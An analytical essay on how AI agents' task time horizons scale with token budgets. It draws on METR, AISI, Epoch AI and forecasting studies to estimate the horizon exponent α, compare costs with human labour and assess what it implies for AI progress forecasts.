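A better study would use tasks that take people from a few minutes to at least 80 hours, with about the same number of tasks in each doubling of length and the same mix of subjects at every length. At least four people should complete each task, which would reduce METR's timing error from 0.78 to 0.39. Some tasks should have continuous scores, which according to METR's survey make better use of each run than pass-or-fail scores.

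The experimenter would then start separate runs at five or more budgets, from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, and tell the agent its budget each time. The experimenter would also randomly assign people deadlines of, say, two, eight or 32 hours, with the same pay rules at each, so that the human slope would be measured too. Repeating a subset of the tasks with a second scaffold would show how much of the exponent is due to the model rather than the scaffold.

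For every run, the researchers would record input, output and reread tokens separately, along with the cost of any experiments and the reason the run ended. They would use one statistical model to jointly estimate the solvable share of tasks at each length, the errors in human time, and b, treating runs that hit their limit as censored. They would report α at 50% and 80% success, against both the limit and average spending. To test the model, they could fit it without the runs at the largest budget and then use it to predict the results of those runs.

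With METR's current precision and a 1,000-fold range of budgets, the standard error of α would be about 0.07, even if the errors at the two ends were independent. That is small enough to distinguish 0.3 from 0.6, or 0.6 from 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take roughly twice as many tasks.

Short capped runs could save some compute by showing which tasks need the large budgets. AISI is working on something similar, a "minimum informative budget" beyond which a larger budget no longer helps a model complete harder tasks. But tokens would be a small part of the total cost. At AISI's average of $10 per run, five runs on each of 230 tasks at five budgets would cost less than $60,000. Having four people complete each of just 40 tasks that take 40 hours would cost $960,000 at $150 an hour, not including pay for anyone who tried and failed.

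## Are returns levelling off or improving in newer models?

AISI reports that newer models gain more from extra tokens than older models. This could mean that a newer model's curve is higher, so that it does longer tasks on any token budget, that its curve is steeper before the plateau, or that it plateaus later. The table illustrates each possibility, starting from a hypothetical older model that can do one-hour tasks with a million tokens, has an α of 0.5 and stops improving at 10 million tokens. Each of the other rows changes one of these properties.

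| Model | Horizon at 1 million tokens | At 10 million | At 100 million | Average α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 hour | 3.2 hours | 3.2 hours | 0.25 |
| Horizon three times as long at every budget | 3 hours | 9.5 hours | 9.5 hours | 0.25 |
| α of 0.8 before the plateau | 1 hour | 6.3 hours | 6.3 hours | 0.40 |
| Plateau at 100 million tokens | 1 hour | 3.2 hours | 10 hours | 0.50 |

Someone who measured only the horizons at 1 million and 100 million tokens would find a higher α for both of the last two models, so they couldn't tell whether a curve was steeper or just levelled off later. Much of the evidence on newer models has this problem.

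### Higher curves

McFadyen and colleagues summarised each curve with three numbers: the score at the largest budget, the budget at which the success rate first passes 5% (the onset), and the average gain per tenfold increase in tokens between the onset and the plateau. They used Kendall's rank correlation to compare each number with the models' release dates. The correlation is 1 if the number rises with every newer model and −1 if it always falls.

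| Benchmark | Score at largest budget | Onset | Slope after onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 0.94 | −0.36 | 0.94 |
| TerminalBench | 0.87 | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| FrontierMath | 0.87 | −0.33 | 0.60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.73 | −0.47 | 0.07 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.41 | −0.33 | 0.20 |
| HealthBench | 0.07 | −0.47 | −0.07 |

Newer models tended to score higher at the largest budget on every benchmark except HealthBench, where there was almost no relationship. They also tended to start succeeding at smaller budgets. The individual correlations are imprecise because every benchmark except the capture-the-flag tasks had only six models. With six models, a correlation of 0.60 means that the newer model had the higher value in 12 of the 15 pairs. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about one time in seven.

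Newer models also need fewer tokens for the same task on some benchmarks. The regressions imply that, for a task of average difficulty, output tokens per solution fell between the oldest and newest models by about 75% on the capture-the-flag tasks, by a third on TerminalBench and by a fifth on SWE-Bench Pro. FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam showed no clear change. But AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of individual tasks, depending on the collection.

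In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, written for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Ruiloba Portilla (2026) found the same upward shift in published benchmark results. He averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use, and the resulting curve rose from one half-year to the next. More training compute also raised the curve. Models trained with about a tenth as much compute needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 111,000 for the models trained with more. He describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two figures differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

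### Later plateaus

On most benchmarks in the MIRI analysis, scores peaked at higher token counts over time. The main exception was a test of reasoning over long documents. Scores still levelled off in every half-year. McFadyen and colleagues saw the clearest difference between generations on FrontierMath, where the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving up to larger budgets.

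The plateau test is sensitive to a few late successes, though, because it applies the threshold of one point per tenfold increase only to the last doubling of the budget. On the 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five runs each, two successes in that doubling among 355 runs are enough for a curve to count as still improving. On the 12 FrontierMath tasks, one is enough among the 60 runs in one feedback condition.

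Models can also level off for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, both the oldest and the newest of the five models levelled off. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have been too weak to get further, while the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, had already completed most of the steps.

The largest budgets come from *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR. A model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code, and the new version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the model never sees. There are 25 programs, and each attempt in the original study had a budget of a billion tokens, or more for the largest programs. One run on a large program took 19 days and cost $2,600, while ordinary software benchmarks cost about $1 to $10 per task.

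Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, failing one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI thinks an engineer without AI would need two to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week and the hourly wage that Kwa and colleagues used, the engineer would cost about $11,500 to $98,000, so the model cost between 0.3% and 2.2% as much. This is below the roughly 3% typical of recent models on METR's shorter tasks, although gotree is one success picked from many attempts.

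Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Import AI (2026) quotes the developers' estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and solved only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. If so, the older models would have levelled off well before the newer one. AISI also mentions a recent model that made progress on MirrorCode that previous models could not, using up to a billion tokens. But a long run is weak evidence on its own, since a model can work for days without getting closer to a solution. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* also reports that every model still failed the most complex tasks.

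MirrorCode doesn't yet give an α. Epoch AI now allows 10 billion tokens per attempt on its leaderboard, but it also dropped the smallest programs and added a seven-day limit, so any difference between the old and new scores would reflect harder tasks and less time as well as the higher token limit. Models have probably also seen some of the original programs during training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt some programs they apparently hadn't memorised and failed to rebuild some they apparently had, but it can't rule out that memorisation helped.

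### Is the slope itself steeper?

The correlations for slope in McFadyen and colleagues' results on cyber tasks, TerminalBench and FrontierMath do not necessarily mean that returns are improving in newer models. They measure slope in percentage points, and a model can gain more points per tenfold increase in compute without any change in α. The next table shows three invented models attempting a benchmark of two-hour tasks. All three have an α of 0.5 and the same steepness (β = 0.86, from METR's fivefold gap between horizons).

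| Model | Horizon at 1 million tokens | Success at 1 million | Success at 10 million | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10 minutes | 11% | 24% | 14 points |
| Newer | 1 hour | 36% | 60% | 24 points |
| Newest | 20 hours | 88% | 95% | 7 points |

Additional tokens help most when the benchmark's difficulty is close to what the model can do. They help less once few unsolved tasks remain. This could explain what Ruiloba Portilla found in two OpenAI models released on the same day. The larger model gained about five times as much per additional token as the smaller one on SciCode, a hard benchmark, but no more on the easier tau2-bench.

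He also fitted a line to the scores from each half-year, up to the peak, to see whether the slope changed over time. He found no consistent trend. Gains per token fell steadily on AIME, a school mathematics contest on which recent models get nearly full marks. They fluctuated on the other benchmarks, though he concludes that some of their slopes have steepened.

These lines are fitted to results from different models, so they don't show how one model's performance changes with a larger budget. Their slopes also depend on whether tokens are measured on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. Suppose an older model gains 30 points between 10,000 and 100,000 tokens, while a newer one gains 60 points between 10,000 and a million. Both gain 30 points per tenfold increase, but the older model gains 0.33 points per thousand tokens and the newer one only 0.06. If the fits use an ordinary scale, as the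 phrase "per additional inference token" suggests, longer useful budgets would lower the measured slope even while models were improving on a logarithmic scale.

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) controlled difficulty much more tightly in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*. They tested five sizes of one model family, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four kinds of puzzle that can be made any length: adding numbers, checking whether brackets match, deciding whether a string has an even number of ones, and finding the item at a given position in a list. Each model attempted 100 puzzles at each of 12 lengths.

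Larger models could solve longer puzzles. On addition, the length at which success falls off grew as parameter count to the power of 0.69, from about 26 numbers for the smallest model to 364 for the largest. But correct answers from larger models weren't noticeably shorter. On the list puzzle, token use grew as roughly the 0.55 power of the list's length in every model, and the tokens needed for a list of a given length scaled with model size to the power of only −0.03. If puzzle length replaces human time in C = a × t^b, neither a nor b clearly changed with model size, and the larger models followed the same line to longer puzzles.

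The interval around −0.03 runs from −0.32 to 0.25, so over a 47-fold range of model sizes, the largest model could need anywhere from 0.3 to 2.6 times as many tokens as the smallest. The largest model also uses far more compute per token. The study compares sizes within a single family, made by training smaller models on the output of DeepSeek's R1, so it can't show whether a new generation of the same size would be more efficient. McFadyen and colleagues did find savings between generations on most of their benchmarks.

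### What a 60% steeper trend implies for α

The best evidence that α is rising comes from AISI, which found that, for models released over the previous year, the frontier trend on cyber tasks was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the horizon grows faster at the larger budget, the ratio of the larger-budget horizon to the smaller-budget one increases, and so does α, which is the logarithm of that ratio divided by ln 20.

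To get a rate, take AISI's earlier estimate that the horizon at 2.5 million tokens doubles every 4.7 months. Its logarithm then rises by ln 2 × 12 / 4.7 ≈ 1.77 a year. A trend 60% steeper rises by 2.83 a year, which is a doubling every 2.9 months. So α rises by

(2.83 − 1.77) / ln 20 ≈ 0.35 a year.

The latest frontier horizons, 2 hours and 14 hours, gave an α of 0.65. Based on the same trends, the horizons a year earlier were about 20 minutes and 50 minutes, which gave an α of 0.30.

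This calculation combines estimates from different periods. The 4.7-month doubling time is for a trend starting in late 2024, while the 60% figure covers only about a year. If the horizon at the small budget doubled every four months during that year, α rose by 0.42, and if it doubled every six months, α rose by 0.28. The result is about as sensitive to the 14-hour horizon, which is longer than any of AISI's tasks. With the starting point fixed, if the true horizon were 10 hours, the trend would be only 41% steeper and α would rise by 0.24 a year. If it were 20 hours, α would rise by 0.47 a year.

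Errors in the human times probably affect comparisons of trends less than they affect single horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for these errors in METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. He couldn't test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks in AISI's data, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and the steepening would be understated.

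Extrapolating the rise in α by even a year in either direction is risky. If the rise continued, α would reach the human slope of one in about a year and 1.35 a year later, when 20 times the tokens would multiply the horizon by 57. Extending the trend backwards makes α negative before about the middle of 2024, which is close to impossible with AISI's scoring because a run that succeeds within 2.5 million tokens also counts as a success at 50 million. Horizons of a few minutes are also hard to compare with longer ones. Because of the flat region that Fithian found in METR's tasks, an old model's horizon could rise from three minutes to 30 with little real improvement, which would give an α of 0.77.

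The rise in average α may come entirely from newer models levelling off at larger budgets, without a steeper slope before the plateau. Suppose every frontier model has an α of 0.65 until it levels off. If last year's model levelled off at 10 million tokens, its horizon grew 2.5-fold from 2.5 to 10 million tokens and then stopped growing, so its average α between 2.5 and 50 million is 0.30. If this year's model keeps improving up to 50 million, its average is 0.65. The later plateau would account for the whole rise, and moving it beyond 50 million would not raise the average over this range any further. No model in the cyber data levelled off that abruptly, but a gradual bend would have a similar effect.

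McFadyen and colleagues' results for individual tasks fit this explanation fairly well. They call a task unlocked if a model solves it in at least two runs. From the oldest to the newest model, the share of unlocked tasks rose by about 49 percentage points on the capture-the-flag tasks and 63 on FrontierMath. Newer models also solved unlocked tasks more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench. These gains were more widespread than the token savings.

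α can rise when models become able to solve more tasks, even if no task takes fewer tokens. In the earlier example, where the solvable share of tasks halved with each tenfold increase in length, α was 0.38 at a five-hour horizon and the limit was ten hours. If the share fell by only a quarter with each tenfold increase, and each solvable task took the same number of tokens as before, α at five hours would be 0.76 and the limit would be about 257 hours. So AISI could measure a rising α even if Laber and colleagues are right that better models don't use fewer tokens per solution.

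### What might be moving the plateau

One explanation is that newer models are better at recovering from their own mistakes. A run that can't recover gains nothing from more tokens, as in the model with a constant failure rate. *FC-SWE* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach coding agents to recover, by having them practise a second attempt with a record of their failed first one. Compared with the same training without that record, the success rate on the first attempt barely changed, from 40.4% to 41.7%, but the share of failures fixed on the second attempt rose from 12.6% to 19.0%, so the agent gained more from the extra attempt.

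The agent trained with at most two attempts, but the benefit extended to 11 attempts, where it solved 70.7% of tasks, compared with 67.3% after a standard form of reinforcement learning and 61.1% before training. The gains still shrank as the agent made more attempts. If developers have trained frontier models on longer tasks in a similar way, those models should plateau later than earlier ones, but an experiment on one coding agent can't show how much of the change comes from such training.

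Models recover from mistakes more easily when feedback reveals them. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that further submissions added 25.2 points when models were told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when they weren't. Without feedback, Claude Opus 4, the oldest of the six models, levelled off before 5 million tokens. With feedback, it was still improving at 5 million.

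The signal can also come from the model itself. *Claim-Level Reliability Assessment for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) compares two ways of using tokens on several candidate solutions: voting, which takes the most common final answer, and checking, which tries to refute individual claims within each solution. In several tests, voting stopped improving or fluctuated as the number of solutions grew, while checking brought steadier gains. Checking helped less when the most common answer was already reliable. A newer model that writes better tests for its own code may likewise plateau later because it can check its work better.

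Context compaction, which replaces earlier steps with a summary, lets an agent keep working when it would otherwise run out of context window. The agent from the earlier example, which adds 2,000 tokens per step, would fill a 200,000-token window after 100 steps and about 10 million total tokens. Without compaction, the run would end there, and the curve would be flat beyond that point however good the model was. McFadyen and colleagues used the same compaction for every model, so it can't by itself explain the differences between generations, unless newer models write better summaries or use them better. Having one model continue from another's summaries would test this.

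### Models from autumn 2026

METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on the model's strong performance on a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. This is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 performs better at that budget, but both models would have to be run at several budgets to tell whether it also improves faster as the budget grows, or where its performance levels off.

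METR's November update on capabilities, by Kinniment and colleagues, extends the measurements to much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on these tasks remains exponential for some abilities, but that models are weaker where the work requires judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models can't run a test to check whether their last draft of this kind of work was good, so a larger budget may help them as little as it did on HealthBench.

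## What each exponent implies for forecasts

A developer can lengthen a model's time horizon by training a better model or by letting the current one use more tokens. The horizon exponent α determines how much the extra tokens lengthen the horizon. In the table, 0.3 is close to the slope from Ord's GPT-5 figures, 0.6 comes from AISI's cyber tasks, and 1 is the slope for people.

| | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 | α = 1 |
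|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon with 10 times the tokens | 2 times as long | 4 times | 10 times |
| Horizon with 100 times the tokens | 4 times as long | 16 times | 100 times |
| Tokens for twice the horizon | 10 times as many | 3.2 times | 2 times |
| Tokens for ten times the horizon | 2,200 times as many | 46 times | 10 times |
| Cost relative to a person at ten times the horizon | 215 times as high | 4.6 times | unchanged |

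The last row uses the rule that a model's cost relative to a person grows as H^(1/α − 1), where H is the horizon. At an α of 0.3, a model that costs 1% as much as a person on one-hour tasks would cost more than twice as much as the person on ten-hour tasks.

### The price of a month's work

The frontier horizon in AISI's cyber tests was 14 hours at 80% success, with a budget of 50 million tokens. Suppose a company wants the same model to do tasks that take a person a month (about 167 hours) and can change only the token budget. The horizon must grow 11.9-fold, which requires 11.9^(1/α) times as many tokens.

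Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that model's prices as $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens and $0.20 per million for text that the model has recently processed. In a long run, most tokens are of this last kind. If they make up 90% of the total, with 8% new input and 2% output (an assumed mix), the average price is

0.90 × $0.20 + 0.08 × $8 + 0.02 × $40 = $1.62 per million.

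AISI's most expensive run cost less than $60. If it used its full 50 million tokens, it cost under $1.20 per million tokens, so $1.62 is in the right range. At the wage Kwa and colleagues used, a month of an engineer's time costs about $24,000.

| α | Tokens for a 167-hour task | Cost | Share of a month's wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 85 billion | $137,000 | 570% |
| 0.6 | 3.1 billion | $5,000 | 21% |
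| 1 | 600 million | $970 | 4% |

The model would cost less than the engineer if α were above about 0.44. Without the discount for repeated text, the average price would be $8.64, and α would have to be above 0.62. At an α of 0.6, the model is therefore cheaper only with the discount. The comparison also depends on which model is used. At OpenAI's prices, the same mix costs $2.70 per million tokens with GPT-6 Astra and $0.54 with GPT-6 Sol, though their horizons would also differ.

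These figures are spending limits, and many runs would finish well below them. The starting horizon is also uncertain, and a low α magnifies any error in it. ErnestScribbler found that METR's horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3. If 14 hours were too long by that factor, the month-long task would take 2.3 times as many tokens at an α of 1, four times as many at 0.6 and 12 times as many at 1/3. The error has less effect on a forecast that extrapolates the trend in horizons. If horizons double every four months, the forecast date would be about five months later.

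The calculation also assumes that the power law continues far beyond the budgets AISI tested. When METR raised Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 to 32 million tokens, its time horizon barely changed. A model that levels off like this might never reach month-long tasks, however large its budget.

### How long the tokens take

A long run takes time as well as money. Mang and colleagues allowed their agents 100 million tokens per day. At that rate, 600 million tokens would take six days, 3.1 billion would take a month, and 85 billion would take more than two years. Anthropic sells a mode of Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times faster, at twice the price for input and output. Even at full speed, the 85-billion-token run would take almost a year.

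The alternative is to divide the work. In its own tests, Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 could coordinate more than a thousand subagents, copies of a model that each take on part of a job. But if a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, a thousand agents speed it up by only

1 / (0.1 + 0.9 / 1,000) ≈ 9.9 times,

so the two-year run would still take almost three months. METR deliberately chooses tasks that nobody can trivially split, so its horizons say little about how much faster a thousand agents would finish a job that does split.

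Making many attempts at the whole task avoids the sequence problem, but the returns can be very low. AlphaCode, an AI system for programming contests, solved over 15% of problems with 1,000 attempts and over 30% with a million, according to METR's survey of metrics. The survey also cites Brown and colleagues (2024), who found that when no program can check the answers, common ways of choosing among them, such as majority voting, stopped improving after several hundred samples.

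### Splitting a trend into budgets and better models

A published trend in time horizons combines the effects of better models and larger budgets. Let M be the factor by which better models lengthen the horizon on an unchanged budget. Then

growth in H = M × (growth in C)^α.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate that METR's horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. At four months, horizons grow eightfold in a year. The 2026 reanalysis of METR's runs found that the AI's cost for solved tasks near the horizon stayed at about 3% of a person's. If that ratio holds, the budget per task also grows eightfold.

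| α | Yearly growth from larger budgets | Yearly growth from better models | Doubling time if budgets stopped growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.9 times | 4.3 times | 5.7 months |
| 0.6 | 3.5 times | 2.3 times | 10 months |
| 1 | 8 times | none | never |

An α of 1 can't be right for this period, because it would mean that none of the growth in time horizons came from better models. AISI's cyber time horizons doubled every 4.7 months even with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens.

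A longer history gives similar shares but is less reliable. Ord estimates that tokens generated per task grew about 100,000-fold over seven years. METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days implies that horizons grew about 8,400-fold over the same period. With an α of 0.3, larger budgets would account for a factor of 32 and better models for the remaining factor of 270. With an α of 0.6, budgets would account for a factor of 1,000 and models for a factor of only eight. But both calculations apply a slope measured on recent models to GPT-2, which could only do tasks that take people a few seconds and probably couldn't have used a large budget.

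The split also depends on what stays fixed. The table asks what would have happened if the number of tokens per task had stayed the same, but longer tasks need more tokens just as they need more wages. Greenblatt's definition of inference scaling instead holds the cost relative to a person fixed. If ρ is that relative cost, the budget grows as ρ × H, and substituting this into the equation above gives

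growth in H = M^(1/(1−α)) × (growth in ρ)^(α/(1−α)).

When ρ stays at 3%, the second factor is one, so all of the eightfold growth is attributed to better models, even though spending per task also rose eightfold.

### Is the extra spending sustainable?

Ord attributes part of METR's trend to unsustainable spending on inference, but according to the reanalysis, extra spending relative to wages would only add to the trend.

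Ord's stronger evidence that spending plays a large role comes from fixed sets of questions. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, he compared Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with an October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5, from which he assumed Sonnet 3.7 was trained. He drew a line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at different token counts and measured how far the older model's score fell below that line. This gap is the gain from better training at an equal number of tokens, and he attributed the rest of the improvement to using more tokens.

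On hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, training added 6 percentage points and using up to 30 times as many tokens added another 28. Longer reasoning produced 82% of the total gain. Its share was 63% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond and 92% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest. Ord points out that a company pays for training once but pays for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model, so it can't spread the cost of longer reasoning across more customers.

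These percentages depend on whether the comparison adds the training or the extra tokens first. Ord also credits the training with teaching the model to use the longer reasoning. If the older model would have gained nothing from 30 times the tokens, all 34 points on MATH depended on the training, and 28 of them depended on the tokens as well. Similarly, on METR's GPT-5 chart, the older GPT-4o levels off at a horizon of around ten minutes, so it doesn't reach GPT-5's two hours at any budget on the chart. The questions in Ord's comparison don't get longer, so every extra token raises the cost relative to a person, whereas on METR's tasks most of the extra tokens could go to longer work.

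I think the cost data favour the reanalysis for tasks of up to several hours, but they don't show how much room there is for further spending. If a company spent as much on the model as on a person, instead of 3% as much, ρ would rise 33-fold. At an α of 0.3, the horizon would grow 4.5-fold, equal to about nine months of progress at the current pace. At an α of 0.6, it would grow about 190-fold, equal to two and a half years. The company can make this jump only once, and further growth would then have to come from better models or from spending more than a person would cost.

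If Ord is right, the horizon with spending capped at 3% of human cost should grow more slowly than the uncapped horizon, and the gap should widen with every generation. If the reanalysis is right, the two should grow at about the same rate, as it found for models released since the start of 2024. AISI's steeper trend at 50 million tokens shows growing returns to a budget that is still cheap, since a $60 run costs only about 5% as much as eight hours of an expert's time. The trend therefore doesn't by itself show that the gap is widening.

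A better test would run several generations of models on tasks that take people days or weeks, all in the same scaffold, with spending capped at 3%, 30% and 100% of the human cost. Unlike in the reanalysis, the agents would be told their cap, and the costs would include failed runs. If the cost of solved tasks starts to rise relative to wages once tasks take people a week, Ord's warning could come true later even though it was wrong about the models he studied.

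### Falling token prices

A high initial price may only delay practical use. Forethought estimated in January 2025 that an expensive version of OpenAI's o3 cost about $3,000 to run on a puzzle that an untrained person would solve for $3. At the time, better algorithms were reducing the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, and compute was getting 1.4 times cheaper a year, so the total cost was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, o3's result would become 1,000 times cheaper in five years and should be affordable in 2030.

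Prices have since fallen faster than that. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of a given level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023, based on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. At that rate, a 1,000-fold reduction takes 2.7 years. The cost of the month-long task, $137,000 at an α of 1/3, would fall to the engineer's wage after about eight months, compared with 15 months if prices fell fourfold a year.

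None of Roodman's benchmarks involves a month of work, so these delays could be longer. Epoch AI gives further reasons why the fall might slow. A model trained on a larger model's output may be too small to be a capable general agent, and such models tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

A tenfold cut in token prices doesn't change α, but it doubles the horizon the same budget can reach if α is 0.3 and quadruples it if α is 0.6. With a low α, falling prices mostly lower the cost of tasks AI can already do, and do much less to make longer tasks affordable.

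The price of tokens also usually falls more slowly than the price of a given level of performance. Fable 5.2 costs 20% less per token than Fable 5.1 and scores 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, up from 32.4%. Roodman's 13-fold figure includes improvements of this kind, so a forecaster who multiplied it by the growth in horizons from better models would count some of the same progress twice.

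### Inference compute in forecasting models

Some forecasts leave out inference compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and that algorithms improve with the compute companies use for experiments. Under their assumptions, the steady growth of both horizons and experiment compute from 2019 to 2025 implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so if experiment compute grows half as fast, horizons do too.

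Whitfill and colleagues applied OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028. Their model predicts that AI will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. The forecast covers only the case in which AI can't speed up research without more compute.

If token budgets grew alongside research compute, the model's estimate of the effect of research compute includes the effect of budgets. In OpenAI's data, horizons and research compute grew at nearly the same rate. If budgets per task also grew at that rate, then with an α of 0.3, budgets would account for 30% of horizon growth and research compute for 70%. If the growth of research compute then halved while budgets kept growing at the same rate, horizons would grow at 65% of their old rate (0.35 + 0.30), not 50%. With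 an α of 0.6, they would grow at 80% of their old rate. But training and inference use the same chips, so companies may not be able to keep budgets growing in a slowdown.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, accounts for inference compute indirectly. Its model predicts when a company will have an "automated coder", meaning that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One version of the model uses METR's horizons to set how capable the AI must be. In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the required 80% horizon from three years to one. The forecasters would assume a longer doubling time if they believed that most of the recent gains came from larger inference budgets.

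Raising budgets alone could produce a one-year horizon only if α were fairly high. If we start from AISI's 14-hour horizon and keep the same token price, a 2,000-hour task would cost about $316,000 at an α of 0.6, slightly more than a year's wages, and $236 million at an α of 1/3.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted that any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on how much AI speeds up a company's engineers and the other on revenue. Both measures reflect whatever companies actually spend on tokens, so the forecaster doesn't need to choose a budget. But they can't show how much of the gain would disappear if spending stopped growing.

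The group's latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), relies on the speed of AI progress. METR estimated that Anthropic is progressing at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI causes roughly 80% of the acceleration. On that basis, the update predicts that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. α still affects what such an AI would cost on long projects.

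All these approaches must assume something about performance at budgets larger than any used in training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) argues that early reasoning models such as o1 stopped improving at roughly the longest reasoning used in their training. By his account, a model trained with up to 100,000 tokens per task would gain nothing from a million. He thinks developers began to overcome this limit only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

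Tillman measures the improvement by comparing a model's gain beyond its training range with the gain that its earlier curve predicts. For example, a model might have a one-hour horizon at the edge of that range and a predicted horizon of four hours with ten times the compute. If it reached 2.5 hours, it would achieve half the predicted gain. Tillman expects this fraction to rise and the range of useful compute budgets to grow as models get better at managing long contexts and working in teams. If he is right, a forecast that uses today's α and plateau would be too low.

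### If α reaches one

As α approaches one, small differences in its value change forecasts greatly. In the worked example, the model costs 4% as much as a person on a 14-hour task. The two costs become equal when the model's relative cost has risen 25-fold, at a task length of 14 × 25^(α/(1−α)) hours.

| α | Task length at which the model costs as much as a person |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 70 hours |
| 0.5 | 350 hours |
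| 0.6 | 1,750 hours, or about ten months |
| 0.8 | 5.5 million hours, or about 2,700 years |
| 1 | None |

For practical purposes, an α of 0.8 at every budget would be as good as an α of 1. AISI's cyber results suggest α rose by roughly 0.35 in a year, and if that trend continued, it could quickly close the remaining gap. But Ord noted in 2025 that scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles suggest new models usually raise the curve without changing its slope.

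A rising α could also make horizons grow faster than exponentially. If better models double the horizon every ten months on a fixed budget, and companies set each task's budget in proportion to what a person would be paid to do it, the doubling time is 10 × (1 − α) months, which is seven months at an α of 0.3, four at 0.6 and one at 0.9. At an α of one, a model that is cheaper than a person at one task length is cheaper at all of them, so its horizon has no limit when its budget is tied to wages, though it remains finite on any fixed budget.

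The agent's curve no longer crosses the human one, so in METR's terms the agent has no finite expenditure horizon. If this held throughout frontier AI research, METR says it would count as "automated AI R&D" under many existing definitions, including those in many AI companies' safety policies. METR's NanoGPT results were far from this, since the agents' exponents fell almost to zero after a few thousand dollars of spending.

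An α of one doesn't by itself make a model competitive, because a model that costs twice as much as a person on one-hour tasks would also cost twice as much on month-long ones. The slope also has to hold at large budgets, not only before the curve bends. The evidence for high values of α comes from tasks with clear signals of success, while most jobs also involve judgement that no program can score.

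Once agents outperform people at every budget, forecasters need other measures. METR suggests describing agents the way economists describe human researchers, by how much a 1% improvement costs or how fast progress grows with spending. Forecasters can also still use the ratio of human to agent cost for the same result, as long as people can achieve that result.
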